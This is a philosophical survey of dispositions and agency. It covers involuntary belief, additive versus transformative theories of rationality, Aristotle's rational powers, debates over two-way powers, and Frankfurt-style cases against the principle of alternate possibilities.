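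Still, he seems right to draw some distinction between the cat and the geranium. Both can be misled, the cat by an empty bowl and the geranium by a lamp too weak to help it. But the geranium only bends towards the lamp, while the cat's mistake can affect many things she does. She may run to the bowl, wait beside it, complain to her owner and look in the food cupboard. She therefore fits part of Schwitzgebel's pattern for believing that there is food about.

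### Believing what one would rather not

If the three kinds of disposition form a simple ranking, every rational disposition is also volitional. Belief is a good test of this, because we can often tell what someone wants to be true before we know what she believes.

A woman finds a lump and desperately hopes that it is harmless. Her doctor shows her the results of a biopsy, and because of this evidence she believes that it is cancer, the opposite of what she wants to be true. A desire for the truth may have led her to read the results, but once she has understood them, she will believe them even if she now wishes she had never asked.

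She also could not change her mind for a reward. If someone offered her a fortune to believe that the lump was harmless, she might want to believe it, and she could say that she did. But the money has no bearing on whether the lump is harmless, so it gives her no grounds for believing it. She could pay a hypnotist, but then she would control only the conditions of her belief, like the man who sniffed pepper to make himself sneeze. By contrast, if someone offered her money to wink, she could simply wink.

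So some rational dispositions have manifestations that don't depend on what the subject wants, and the simple ranking fails. Whether a disposition is rational is a separate question from whether it is voluntary, in the broad sense that its manifestations depend on what the subject wants, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Voluntary | Not voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rational** | Tamar walks to Covent Garden because there is a station there | The patient believes that the lump is cancer because of the biopsy |
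| **Not rational** | A man empties a bowl of nuts while he talks, because he likes them | His pupils contract in torchlight |

Some emotions belong in the same category as the patient's belief. She is afraid because of what the biopsy shows, and if the laboratory rang to say it had mixed up the samples, her fear would probably subside. Hunter would resist grouping belief and fear together. He says that fear and hope are responses to reasons, while to believe something is to have a reason to respond to. If she knows that a snake is dangerous, this can be her reason for fearing it, but not for believing that it is dangerous, because she must already believe that to know it. But he allows that people also reason their way to beliefs, and the patient has done so.

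Matthew Boyle and Pamela Hieronymi argue that believing is a rational activity, although they agree that it is neither voluntary nor intentional. They object that calling the patient's belief involuntary can make it sound like something that happens to her. Hieronymi says that a belief is the person's own present view of things, unlike an automatic email reply, which someone sets up and then leaves to act on her behalf. If we ask the patient why she believes that she has cancer, we expect her to give her grounds, but we don't ask for her grounds when her pupils contract.

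The difficulty is to say what sort of activity it could be. Koziolek, in *Belief as an Act of Reason*, shows what is at stake by listing four claims that can't all be true:

- Belief is a state.
- People are directly responsible for their beliefs.
- They can be directly responsible for their beliefs only if those beliefs are themselves exercises of rational agency.
- No state can be an exercise of agency.

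Most philosophers give up the second claim and say that people are responsible for their beliefs only indirectly, through what they do to form and check them. Boyle instead gives up the first. On his view, a person who believes something is exercising her "power to be persuaded by reasons" for as long as she believes it.

Koziolek objects that belief fails Boyle's own test for an activity. An activity is complete at every moment, unlike a process that is heading for a result. If a man was strolling, then he strolled, but if he was walking to the shop, he may never have got there. Boyle wants belief to be like strolling. But "While I was believing that today was Friday, I fried an egg" sounds wrong, whereas "While I was strolling" sounds fine. Boyle replies that believing needn't involve any commotion. Koziolek grants that some activities involve none, such as standing still holding a glass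 of whisky. But people do say "I was holding a glass", so the lack of commotion doesn't explain why they don't say "I was believing".

English grammar can't settle what belief is, but Boyle still has to explain the grammatical evidence. Koziolek proposes that belief is both a state and an actualisation of the believer's rational capacities. In dispositional terms, the patient is disposed to be persuaded by evidence, and her believing that she has cancer is the manifestation of that disposition.

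A belief can be a manifestation of one disposition and still be a disposition itself, as Ryle and Schwitzgebel say it is. An iron bar, for example, is disposed to become magnetic if someone strokes it with a magnet. The bar manifests this disposition by acquiring another, the disposition to attract iron filings. In the same way, the patient's responsiveness to evidence may show itself in a new set of dispositions to act, feel and infer. So the same belief could be an involuntary manifestation of one disposition and help to explain many voluntary manifestations of others.

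In *Précis of On Believing*, Hunter agrees that nobody can draw a conclusion at will, because an inference is always a response to how things seem to the person drawing it. But he thinks inference is still voluntary. Examples from logic obscure this, because it is hard to see how someone could accept the premises of a simple valid argument and not draw the conclusion. He says that when the evidence is good but not conclusive, it is up to the person whether and when to draw the conclusion, and that by making up her mind she becomes responsible for what she believes.

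Suppose a mechanic hears a rattle that usually means a loose exhaust, though it could be something else. He can conclude that the exhaust is loose, or he can wait, and neither would be unreasonable. He also knows what he is concluding and why, as people generally do when they act voluntarily.

One could reply that the mechanic can choose only whether to go on looking. If he stops, he will find himself believing that the exhaust is loose, or that it probably is, depending on how strong the evidence seems. If he could also choose his conclusion, a small bribe ought to be enough to settle it. Suppose that his employer offers him ten pounds to be convinced by lunchtime. To earn the money, he could easily stop looking, but it doesn't seem that he could become convinced, even though the evidence permits it.

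Hunter could answer that this shows only that inference isn't *at will*, and he never claimed it was. Only evidence can persuade the mechanic, so his range of reasons is narrower than a winker's, but within that range he still settles the question for himself. If so, Hunter is using "voluntary" for what a person settles, whereas in the table it means what depends on her wants. He and Boyle are then closer than they look, since both think that a believer makes up her own mind but can't do it for money.

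The bribe does point to a real difference between believing and acting. The woman at dinner could wink to amuse a friend, to win a bet or to show that she can, and she could also choose not to wink. The patient can't believe that she is well for any of these purposes. Some theories of free will suggest that recognising reasons, and responding differently when the reasons differ, is enough for control. If it were, people would control their beliefs as fully as their winks.

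### Whether reason is added to desire or changes it

People and rats both have desires, even if rational dispositions aren't simply desire-triggered ones with something added. Whether a person's hunger is the same sort of state as a rat's is a separate question.

Boyle (2016), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, calls a theory additive if it first explains perception and desire without mentioning any ability to reflect on reasons. The theory then adds that ability as an independent capacity, which monitors and regulates what the creature was already doing. Reid's three levels of human life come close to this. According to Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, much recent work on how the body shapes the mind is also additive, because it treats reasoning as a separate layer on top of our skilled dealings with our surroundings.

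Boyle opposes additive theories with what he calls *transformative* ones. On a transformative theory, reason changes what it is for a human being to perceive or want something, rather than being an extra part that human beings have and rats lack. Aquinas leans toward this view when he allows human desires some share of freedom.

Boyle argues that additive theories face an "interaction problem". Suppose a man's hunger is the same as a rat's, a state that pushes him towards food. Through reason, he can notice the push, as he might notice that the wind is blowing him towards a bakery. But the wind doesn't give him a reason to go in, and it is hard to see why a push from inside would. Since people ordinarily have a reason to eat when they are hungry, Boyle thinks that their hunger must already belong to reason in some way. Perhaps a hungry man sees bread as something worth eating.

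The case of the man on steroids suggests an answer. Before he saw his doctor, he could have treated his hunger as a sign that he needed food. A sign can give someone a reason even if the sign has nothing to do with reason, as a rattle gives a mechanic a reason to look at the exhaust. When the man learned that the tablets were causing his hunger, he stopped trusting the sign. The additive theory seems to describe this very well.

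A man at dinner doesn't normally consult his hunger as he would a fuel gauge. He sees that the soup looks good and eats it. *Kantians Desire* distinguishes acting on a desire in this way from merely responding to it as a feature of one's circumstances. If the additive theory implies that every hungry man responds to his hunger in that detached way, it wrongly generalizes from an unusual case. *Kantians Desire* argues, however, that if there is a problem about how desires give people reasons, it doesn't come from the view that desires are not products of reason.

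The best argument on the additive side starts from perception. A cat and her owner both see a fish on the table. If reason transforms human perception, the owner's seeing is different in kind from the cat's. *Transformative Theories of Rationality* contains an argument that if other animals don't perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, they don't perceive at all. Cats obviously do see fish, so the transformative theory would face a serious problem.

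The argument depends on distinguishing two things reason might contribute, knowledge and reflection. Only the owner can ask herself whether the light is distorting what she sees. But both she and the cat can find out by looking that there is a fish on the table, and they may do so in exactly the same way. If the owner's only extra ability is reflection, we need not suppose that it changes what seeing is.

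Boyle's supporters could reply that two things may differ in kind and the same word can still apply to both. Penguins and trout both swim, though they do it differently. Similarly, the cat and her owner may both see, each in her own way. This is a fair reply to the claim that the cat wouldn't see at all, but Boyle's supporters must still say what differs when the owner merely glances at the fish without thinking about it.

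An argument about seeing also doesn't settle the question about wanting. Rats and people can both lose interest in working for a food they no longer like, but a transformative theory can allow for such similarities, as it can for the fish. Desires that reason fails to change are more telling. The man on steroids stays just as hungry after deciding that his hunger means nothing, and Larry still can't take a red sweet after concluding that his aversion is silly. If reason were part of what their hunger and aversion are, we might expect those states to change more easily.

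A transformative theorist could say that Larry's aversion is still unlike a rat's because he can find it embarrassing, apologise for it, and wish to be rid of it. An additive theorist will agree that he can do all this, but say that the embarrassment belongs to the reasoning Larry has and the rat lacks, and that the aversion itself is much the same in both.

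## Powers to act or refrain: Aristotle and the two-way view

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished powers that can produce opposite effects from powers that can produce only one. A doctor who knows how to cure a patient also knows how to make him worse, whereas a fire's heat can warm things but can't chill them. Kenny drew on this distinction when he argued that a woman who can speak French may stay silent even though nothing prevents her from speaking. Several philosophers now think that a similar distinction separates agents from everything else.

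### Heat and medicine

Aristotle introduces the division in the second chapter of Book Theta. Non-rational powers, such as the power to heat, can belong to living or lifeless things. Rational powers belong to the part of a living thing that reasons, and his examples are arts, in the old sense of skills based on knowledge. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, explains that an art counts as a power because it is an origin of change in something else. Medicine, for example, changes patients, and a doctor who treats herself changes herself as a patient.

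A rational power can produce contrary effects, whereas a non-rational power has only one. Aristotle explains this by saying that an art includes an account of its aim, and that the same account covers the opposite. Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, illustrates this with an ancient theory that health is a proper balance of hot and wet elements in the body. Anyone who knows this also knows that disease is a lack of that balance. We can't define health in terms of disease, because a body can be out of balance in countless ways that have only the lack of balance in common. So Aristotle holds that medicine is about health in its own right and about disease only indirectly.

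Nobody needs medical training to make someone ill, but Plato's *Hippias Minor* suggests that a doctor could do it more reliably. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a journal's special issue on two-way powers, Plato was the first Western philosopher to discuss such powers. In the dialogue, Socrates argues that only someone who can tell the truth about arithmetic can lie about it. Suppose that two people want to mislead a friend who asks whether 91 is a prime number. The one who knows that 91 is 7 times 13 can be sure of misleading him, while the other has to guess and may tell him the truth by accident.

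Grgić makes a similar claim about building. A builder can deliberately put up a roof that will fall in, but Grgić thinks that someone who has never learned to build and tries to make an unusable house would succeed only by luck. This seems too strong, since most of us could build an unusable house quite reliably. But we couldn't build one that looked sound and collapsed a week later, as planned.

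### What decides between contraries

In the fifth chapter of Theta, Aristotle considers how a power for contraries ever takes effect. His argument has five steps.

1. When something with a non-rational power meets something it can affect, in suitable conditions, it must act. For example, a fire next to some wax must heat it.
2. A rational power is a single power for contrary effects.
3. If a rational power also had to act whenever it met something it could affect, it would produce both contrary effects at once.
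4. This is impossible, since no doctor can make the same patient healthy and ill at the same time.
5. So something else must decide which effect occurs, and this is desire or choice.

"Choice" here translates *prohairesis*, a desire that someone forms by deliberating.

The third step assumes that the same conditions suit both effects. An air conditioner may heat a room when the temperature falls below 18 degrees and cool it when it rises above 24. Because these effects have different triggers, the air conditioner never does both at once and doesn't need a desire to determine which it does. But a doctor can heal or harm the same patient in the same circumstances with the same drugs. Since her surroundings don't determine which she will do, something about her must determine it.

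However, Aristotle thinks that anyone who has a rational power, has a deciding desire to exercise it and is in the right circumstances *must* exercise it. He sees no need to add "if nothing external prevents it", because he counts the absence of obstacles among the conditions for having the power. (Choi and Gundersen similarly say that the packed glass is disposed to break only in the absence of padding.) So a doctor who has a patient, the right drugs and a decisive desire to heal will necessarily heal, just as the wax necessarily gets hot.

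This makes choice look like one more stimulus. If we count desires among the conditions, healing and harming have different triggers after all, just as heating and cooling do in the air conditioner.

Aristotle could reply that the doctor's desire comes from reasoning, which an air conditioner doesn't do. On Grgić's reading, desire moves the body to do what reasoning has already picked out, and does not determine which half of a rational power is exercised. Suppose that a builder wants to make money and concludes that the best way is to put up a house. This conclusion gives him a desire to build. He then works out that he has to start with the foundations, and his desire moves his body to lay them.

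This is a real difference in where the stimulus comes from, but not in what happens once it is there. If earlier events guaranteed the builder's reasoning and desires, they would also guarantee that he would dig the foundations.

Grgić draws a stronger conclusion. He distinguishes having a power in general, as a builder does even on holiday, from having the power to act here and now, with particular bricks. (The tennis player's general and specific abilities differ similarly.) In his view, the power to act here and now already includes the desire, so it isn't a power for contraries. The builder on holiday is able to build well or badly, but by the time he picks up the spade, he has the power to do only what he has decided on. If Grgić is right, Aristotle's agent could not still go either way at the moment of action.

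### Two-way powers as the mark of an agent

A two-way power, in the modern sense, is a single power to do something or its opposite. The *Introduction* traces how the idea moved from crafts to the will. In late antiquity, Stoic thinkers came to treat the will as a power to make choices. Augustine adopted this view, and medieval philosophers argued about how far reason binds the will. Suppose Peter concludes, out of fear, that it would be best all things considered to deny Christ. Godfrey of Fontaines thought that Peter's will would have to follow this judgement, but John Duns Scotus thought that Peter could still choose not to deny Christ, or make no choice at all.

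Recent versions of the two-way view differ about which power is two-way and who has it. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, uses the idea to characterise human agency. She holds that acting itself is a two-way power, so whenever we have the power to act, we also have the power not to.

E. J. Lowe applied the idea to the will. As Buckareff explains in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Lowe thought that people exercise the will in response to reasons. He also thought that the will is not a causal power, because someone can exercise it without producing any effect. For example, a man whose arm has gone numb overnight can will to raise it without the arm moving.

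Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, attributes two-way powers far more widely, to many animals, including some fairly lowly ones that we might hesitate to call rational. Lowe's version would include an animal only if it could respond to reasons. The dispute about whether Hunter's cat is rational shows that which animals qualify depends heavily on what counts as responding to reasons.

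In a passage Buckareff quotes, Alvarez argues that a woman on a bus does not have two one-way powers, one to stand up and another to stay in her seat. Her argument is a version of Aristotle's. A one-way power must take effect when the conditions for it are met, so if the woman had both powers and the opportunity to use both, she would both stand up and not stand up. Steward argues in the same way about standing and sitting at a particular moment.

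This argument, like Aristotle's, assumes that the conditions for standing and for sitting can be met together. But the conditions for standing might include that the person wants to stand more than she wants to sit. If so, the two sets of conditions are never met together, and two one-way powers are enough.

Steward expects her opponents to say something like this, and replies that to act is to *settle* something. When the woman stands up, she settles whether she will stand, and she couldn't do this if earlier events had already settled it. An agent must therefore be able to act or not act even if we hold fixed everything up to that moment, including what she wants and why. But she needn't think about it. Steward believes animals settle such matters throughout their waking lives, mostly without deciding anything.

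This view is incompatible with determinism. Lowe also thought two-way powers were incompatible with determinism, but according to the *Introduction*, Alvarez has explored ways of reconciling them.

A radium atom may or may not decay at noon, and perhaps nothing beforehand determines which. If being able to go either way is enough for a two-way power, then radium has one. Steward accepted this conclusion in a 2012 book but now thinks it was a mistake. A bowl of water has, at noon, the power to dissolve salt at noon, because salt added then will begin to dissolve. But nobody can make a radium atom decay specifically at noon. If it happens to decay then, she says, it takes part in a random event and doesn't exercise a power to decay at that moment.

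This gives us a reason to exclude the atom, but it raises a question about the woman on the bus. Suppose two women have exactly the same thoughts, wants and reasons until noon, when one stands up and the other doesn't. Why say that the first woman settled the matter, and not that she took part in a random event? Steward says she has answered this worry at length in her book.

The *Introduction* describes how Thomas Pink and Vanessa Carr deal with a related problem. Pink thinks that an agent determines what happens although she could have determined something else. He concludes that her power isn't causal, because a cause either has to determine its result or doesn't determine it at all. Carr objects that nothing, causal or not, can determine a result in the way Pink describes. She suggests that an action does guarantee its result, but only because the result isn't separate from the action.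 For example, the woman's standing up guarantees that her legs straighten, because that is part of standing up. This is true, but it doesn't explain what makes it up to her whether she stands up.

### Frost's dilemma

Kim Frost has argued that, on some plausible assumptions, there couldn't be any two-way powers. Steward quotes his argument, which has four premises.

1. Powers differ from one another at least partly in what they are powers to do.
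2. Either a single description covers everything that would count as exercising a supposedly two-way power, or no single description does.
3. If a single description covers it all, the power is really one-way, and the description tells us what the one way is.
4. If no single description covers it all, we have at best a combination of one-way powers.

Frost concludes that two-way powers aren't different enough from one-way powers, or from combinations of them, to distinguish free agents from everything else.

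To support the third premise, he points out that someone can cry on any day of the week without having a seven-way power, because crying is the same kind of act on every day. Similarly, if refraining is just a special kind of acting, the power to act or refrain is simply the power to act. The fourth premise covers the case in which acting and refraining have nothing in common. The agent is then like an air conditioner with a heater and a cooler in the same box. She may well need both powers to be free, but neither has to be special.

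Frost thinks a two-way power could still escape the dilemma. He rejects what he calls *Canonicalism*, the thesis that whenever something exercises a power, it does what the power is properly specified as a power to do. Suppose medicine is properly specified as a power to heal. A doctor who poisons someone isn't healing him, but she is still exercising that power, because she uses her knowledge of the steps towards health to reverse them. So a single power with one proper description can be exercised in two opposed ways.

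This works well for medicine. Steward doubts that it extends to French, chemistry or mathematics, where it is hard to say what the opposite would be. But Plato's arithmetician can use her knowledge of mathematics to give false results, and a comedian needs to know French well to speak it terribly on purpose. More seriously, Frost's solution doesn't seem to cover ordinary refraining, since a woman who thinks of winking at dinner but keeps a straight face isn't applying an account of winking in reverse.

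Steward instead rejects the third premise. She accepts that agency has only one kind of exercise, which is acting. She takes the "two ways" to be ways things might go when someone has a power and everything is in place for her to use it. A singer with an opportunity to sing may sing or not sing, although only singing exercises her power to sing. Frost had complained that there is nothing especially deep about the number two. Steward answers that two is special here because of its connection with negation, since the singer can either exercise her power or not.

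This answers the dilemma as Frost states it, but it relies heavily on the claim that ordinary powers have to take effect when the conditions are right. Buckareff mentions that Mumford and Anjum deny this, because they think causes never strictly guarantee their effects. If they are right, salt might fail to dissolve even when the conditions are right, and water would have a two-way power by Steward's definition. She couldn't exclude water for the reason she gives for excluding radium, because adding salt is a way of getting water to dissolve it.

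Steward also has doubts about the first premise, because we can use the same verb for what different things do. A doctor and a drug can both cure malaria, and a man and a fallen log can both dam a stream. The doctor cures people by knowing what to prescribe and the drug by interacting with a parasite, so perhaps these are different powers. But she says that two drugs that cure malaria in different ways share a power. She therefore needs a reason to think that the doctor and a drug have different powers when the two drugs don't. The obvious reason is that the doctor's power is two-way, but Frost disputes this.

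### Refraining

Usually, not doing something isn't an exercise of a power. A passenger who reads a novel all the way home on the bus doesn't sing, but if singing never crossed her mind, she hasn't refrained from it. Steward could still say that the passenger has allowed things to go one way when they could have gone another.

Refraining involves more than this. The woman at dinner keeps a straight face *because* her host is watching. We can ask for her reason for not winking, whereas the passenger could only say that singing hadn't occurred to her. Some refrainings may themselves be actions. In an example Steward adapts from Alvarez, a person may snub someone by not greeting him in the street.

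Buckareff distinguishes two ways of refraining. Someone may refrain from raising her arm by actively keeping it at rest, or she may not raise it while her power to do so remains ready in case circumstances change. In the second case, she might look the same on camera as someone who had never thought of raising an arm. To tell whether she is refraining, we have to ask what would have happened in other circumstances, as we do with winks and blinks. The woman at dinner, for example, would have winked if the host had looked away.

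A rational disposition can show itself in what someone leaves undone. When a man doesn't salt his soup because his doctor advised against it, he exercises his capacity to act on what he takes to be good advice. He might have exercised the same capacity by salting the soup if the doctor had told him to eat more salt. It would be odd to say that he exercises his power to salt soup by not salting it.

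But a single description covers both cases, since either way he does what he thinks he has reason to do. By Frost's third premise, his capacity to act on reasons is therefore a one-way power, though it can show itself in many ways. A defender of two-way powers will object that the man could also have ignored the advice. But if he had ignored it because he liked salt, we could say that he saw this as a better reason, and the description would still fit. It would fail only if he could see the same reasons in the same light and still either follow the advice or ignore it.

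### Two-way powers made from one-way powers

Buckareff accepts that people making decisions think of themselves as able to decide either way, but denies that this requires a special kind of power. Complex things have many powers that derive from the powers and arrangement of their parts. A molecule can form bonds because of the powers of its atoms and the relations between them, and a person can see because of the powers of the parts of her visual system. Buckareff thinks two-way powers derive from one-way powers in the same way.

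In Buckareff's example, a host offers Soren cherry pie. Soren craves the pie but also wants to avoid empty calories. He isn't on a diet, so he has no policy to follow, and he intends to make up his mind. Each of these mental states contributes powers, some in favour of eating the pie and others against it. Buckareff measures their strength on a scale from 0 to 1 and supposes that the balance starts at 0.5, favouring neither option.

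If the pie smells and looks especially good, the powers that favor eating it outweigh those that oppose it, and Soren decides to eat it. If the pie is old and he is full, he decides not to. If the opposing powers cancel out, he doesn't decide at all. This view doesn't imply that he would both eat the pie and not eat it, so Alvarez's argument doesn't refute it.

Buckareff complains that theories on which two-way powers don't derive from anything else fail to explain why an agent exercises the power in one way and not the other. On these theories, reasons can influence her, but she could have had the same reasons and done the opposite. Lowe compared people who want a deeper explanation to little children who don't know when to stop asking "why?". Buckareff also complains that such theories are closer to Scotus than to Aristotle, who at least says that desire activates the power.

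It is not clear that Buckareff explains much more. If our only evidence that the balance favoured the pie is that Soren ate it, Schroeder's objection to desires inferred from the action itself applies to the balance too. Buckareff stipulates his numbers rather than measuring them. But we can sometimes find out how strongly a creature wants something before it acts, as psychologists did by turning rats against a food. In such cases, we could test his kind of explanation, which is an advantage over Lowe's.

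Buckareff also objects that an irreducible two-way power would be a non-physical property. He uses an argument from Susan Schneider to conclude that anything with such a property is at least partly non-physical, so anyone who believes in irreducible two-way powers would be committed to a form of mind-body dualism. He admits that his argument is fairly quick. Steward suggests that life may bring a new kind of power into the world, and someone who agrees could insist that this power belongs to a wholly physical animal. Buckareff's argument may persuade people who think that every physical property reduces to simpler ones, but others will reject that assumption.

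Even if two-way powers can derive from one-way powers, Soren may not have the kind of power that defenders of two-way powers wanted. Suppose the balance of his powers is almost entirely against eating the pie. Buckareff says that Soren still has the power to decide to eat it, because some of his powers are directed at doing so. But Reid's hungry dog still wants the meat it leaves alone for fear of a beating. If having opposed inclinations is enough, the dog has a two-way power as well.

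Buckareff has in mind more sophisticated agents than the dog, but it would be better if he said what their sophistication adds. After the doctor's news, for example, the man on steroids distrusted his hunger but felt it as strongly as before. Buckareff could count the news as one more power opposing the hunger, but he would then need to explain how discrediting a desire differs from outweighing it.

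### Whether Aristotle was writing about freedom

Frost objects to Steward's terminology as well as her theory. He thinks her use of "two-way power" risks misrepresenting the history, because in the Aristotelian tradition the term means a power with two kinds of exercise. He suggests that the power she describes is closer to Reid's "active power".

Steward replies that Aristotle has her notion too. In the translation she uses, "the animal" does whichever of two things it decisively desires. Aristotle also mentions desire, not only choice, so she thinks he is interested in powers that many animals have.

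Campbell rejects this reading. The Greek sentence doesn't contain the word "animal", because its verbs have no stated subject, and the surrounding lines show that Aristotle is talking about whoever has a rational power. Campbell also objects that Aristotle allows choice only to adult humans, but this may miss Steward's point, since she seems to mean that he allows *desire* to animals. Campbell's other objections still make her reading unlikely. That leaves open whether other animals have rational powers, and *Aristotle on μετὰ λόγου capacities and voluntary animal locomotion. Part two* challenges the usual view that only humans do.

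Alvarez relies on Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that whenever acting is "in our power" (in the translation she uses), so is not acting. Campbell points out that the Greek phrase means "up to us" and is unrelated to Aristotle's word for a power. Aristotle is arguing that people are responsible for vice as well as virtue, so he needs to show that we, and not nature, necessity or chance, are the cause of what we fail to do, as a captain who could have steered his ship to safety is the cause of the shipwreck. We can be responsible for both acts and omissions in this sense without having a single power that we exercise in both.

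Campbell even denies that healing and harming are exercises of medical knowledge. In his view, a doctor exercises that knowledge by *thinking* about what health or disease is, and needs other powers, including desire, to produce either one. Medicine concerns two opposites because of how health and disease are related, not because of any special fact about human agents.

Grgić also thinks that rational powers have little to do with having alternatives. He restricts them to the arts and to teaching. When Aristotle says that a step in a cure is up to the doctor, Grgić takes him to mean only that she can take that step at this point. Similarly, framing the roof is up to a builder only after the foundations are laid. A doctor who wants revenge may decide to use her medical knowledge to kill her enemy without ever considering that she could use it to cure him.

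Frost agrees about freedom. The *Introduction* reports his argument, in a 2026 paper, that Aristotle's two-way powers require systematic knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to understand how health is connected with many other things, such as body temperature. Frost says in the paper's abstract that, for Aristotle, both contrary exercises are "no accident, relative to the power". Medical knowledge explains how a doctor can poison someone as well as cure him. Frost thinks later theories tend to lose this advantage. Steward's singer illustrates the problem, because her power to sing explains how she can sing but not why she stays silent.

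Aristotle doesn't treat virtues as two-way. Plato's Socrates had argued that if justice is a craft, only a just person can commit injustice at will, though he admitted wavering about it. According to the *Introduction*, Aristotle rejected the comparison with craft because virtuous acts come from a firm and unchangeable character. Grgić adds that when someone greets an acquaintance out of friendliness, her virtue governs both what she wants and how she goes about getting it. She doesn't have a separate piece of social knowledge that a desire then puts to use.

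On this view, an honest accountant's arithmetic is a two-way power, because she may know how to use it to falsify the accounts as well as to keep them accurately. Her honesty is a one-way disposition, because it disposes her only to keep them accurately. Yet Aristotle thinks that virtuous people *choose* what they do. If he is right, someone can choose an action that manifests a one-way disposition, and choosing doesn't require a two-way power.

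## Is choosing only a more complicated way of responding?

An honest accountant who chooses to keep accurate accounts manifests her honesty. That makes her choice sound rather like what a fragile glass does when someone knocks it. Her situation is more complicated than a knock, and her character is more complicated than the structure of glass, but it isn't obvious that there is any other difference. We can put the worry as an argument:

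1. What a person chooses depends on what she takes to be her reasons and on her character.
2. If what something does depends in this way on its situation and on what it is like, it is manifesting a disposition.
3. To manifest a disposition is to respond to a stimulus.
4. So choosing is a kind of responding.

The woman who keeps a straight face at dinner because her host is watching seems to fit this description. If she had been less tactful, she would have winked anyway.

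"Depends" can be read in two ways. If it means that the woman's reasons and character settle what she chooses, Steward will reject premise 1, because Steward thinks that agents settle matters that nothing beforehand had settled. If it means only that they influence her choice, Steward can accept premise 1 and question premise 2, since a reason may influence a choice without fully accounting for it. A defender of the argument can reply that some dispositions only make their manifestations likely, and that the woman may simply be very likely to keep a straight face.

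Kenny would reject premise 2 for another reason, which is that the woman is exercising an ability she could have left unused. Hunter would reject it too, because he denies that reasons cause people to act. Premise 3 is false as it stands, because a radium atom decays without anything triggering it. But that hardly helps to distinguish choosing from responding, because something did prompt her choice.

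Many philosophers accept the conclusion and aren't worried by it. Whales are mammals, but that doesn't make them much like mice. These philosophers still have to explain what makes choosing a special kind of responding. Frankfurt's explanation is that people care which of their desires move them, while John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza appeal to how people respond to reasons. Vihvelin, Fara and Michael Smith think the relevant powers are ordinary dispositions, or bundles of them.

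### A choice without an alternative

If people can choose only when they could have chosen otherwise, then choosing clearly differs from responding, since nobody thinks that a glass could have refrained from breaking. Philosophers have mostly discussed this requirement in connection with blame. According to the *principle of alternate possibilities*, people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done something else. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false, using cases in which a man makes up his own mind although only one outcome is possible.

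Frankfurt begins with threats. Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he isn't responsible for what he does. But suppose he stays calm and acts only on his original decision, though he would have given in to the threat if he had needed to. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is fully responsible, because the threat had nothing to do with why he acted.

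One could object that Jones might have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. So Frankfurt introduces Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make Jones decide as he wishes, perhaps by manipulating Jones's brain. But Jones decides on that action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

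Jones could not have ended up deciding otherwise, but he decided exactly as he would have if Black had been absent, so it is hard to deny that he chose. The case relies on Reid's distinction between a cause that would have been enough to produce an action and the cause that actually produced it.

A defender of alternatives can look for some power that Black has left Jones. Black needs a way of knowing what Jones is about to do, and Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Jones could then still have either twitched or not twitched. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, calls possibilities like this "flickers of freedom" and argues that they are too slight to matter. If the twitch just happens to Jones, his control over his decision can't come from the fact that the twitch might not have happened.

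David Widerker and Robert Kane raised a harder problem about the twitch. If it guarantees Jones's decision, then the decision was settled before he made it, and anyone who thinks that this rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones can still decide the other way after the twitch, when Black has already relaxed. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers in reply a new example that needs no sign. An intervener starts a process in a man's brain that will make him decide at a certain moment to steal a car, unless he makes that decision on his own at that moment. He does decide on his own, so the process never takes effect.

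Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, objects to all cases of this kind because they need something that could make a man perform an action he cannot avoid performing, which she thinks is inconsistent with the idea of acting. If she is right, Black could move Jones's body but could not make him act, so Jones had the alternative of not acting at all. Her objection follows naturally from her view that acting is a two-way power, but someone who rejects that view has little reason to accept it. Even Frankfurt grants that it was in a way up to Jones whether he acted on his own or because Black intervened.

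Fara replies that Jones never lost the ability to do otherwise. Black would only have masked it, as a vacuum chamber masks the flammability of wood. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, agrees that Jones keeps a general ability to do otherwise but denies that he has the specific ability to do so while Black's device is in place. She argues that the specific ability is the one that matters when we excuse people. Ben, who is tied to a chair while a child drowns, still has the general ability to swim, but nobody blames him for not swimming.

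Whittle then supposes that Black leaves the device in Jones's head for life and programs it with every decision he wants Jones to make. By a series of coincidences, Jones always makes those decisions on his own, so the device never has to intervene. Fara says that a barrel nailed permanently to a restaurant floor is no longer disposed to roll. By the same standard, Jones has lost even his general ability to do otherwise. Yet he seems just as responsible for his decisions as anyone else.

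These cases make it plausible that someone can choose without being able to bring about a different choice. But Black is not part of the process by which Jones makes up his mind. If Jones had seen stronger reasons against the action, that process would have started to lead him the other way, which is why Black has to keep watching him. So Jones still differs from the glass, even if he lacks an alternative.

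### Caring which desire wins

In an essay reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), Frankfurt described the wanton, a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Frankfurt thinks people have *second-order desires*, which are desires about their own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. A *second-order volition* is a desire to be moved to act by a particular desire, as when a man with work to finish wants to act on his wish to concentrate rather than his wish to go to the pub.

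A wanton has no second-order volitions, so it does not care which of its desires ought to move it to act. Frankfurt holds that all nonhuman animals that have desires are wantons, and so are very young children. A wanton can still work out cleverly how to get what it wants, and it can put off satisfying one desire because another is stronger.

Frankfurt compares two addicts, both of whom will inevitably take the drug. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. The other, a wanton, may also want both to take the drug and to avoid it, but he has no preference about which desire should prevail. The unwilling addict loses when he takes the drug because he is on the side of his desire to refrain, while the wanton can't win or lose because he hasn't taken a side.

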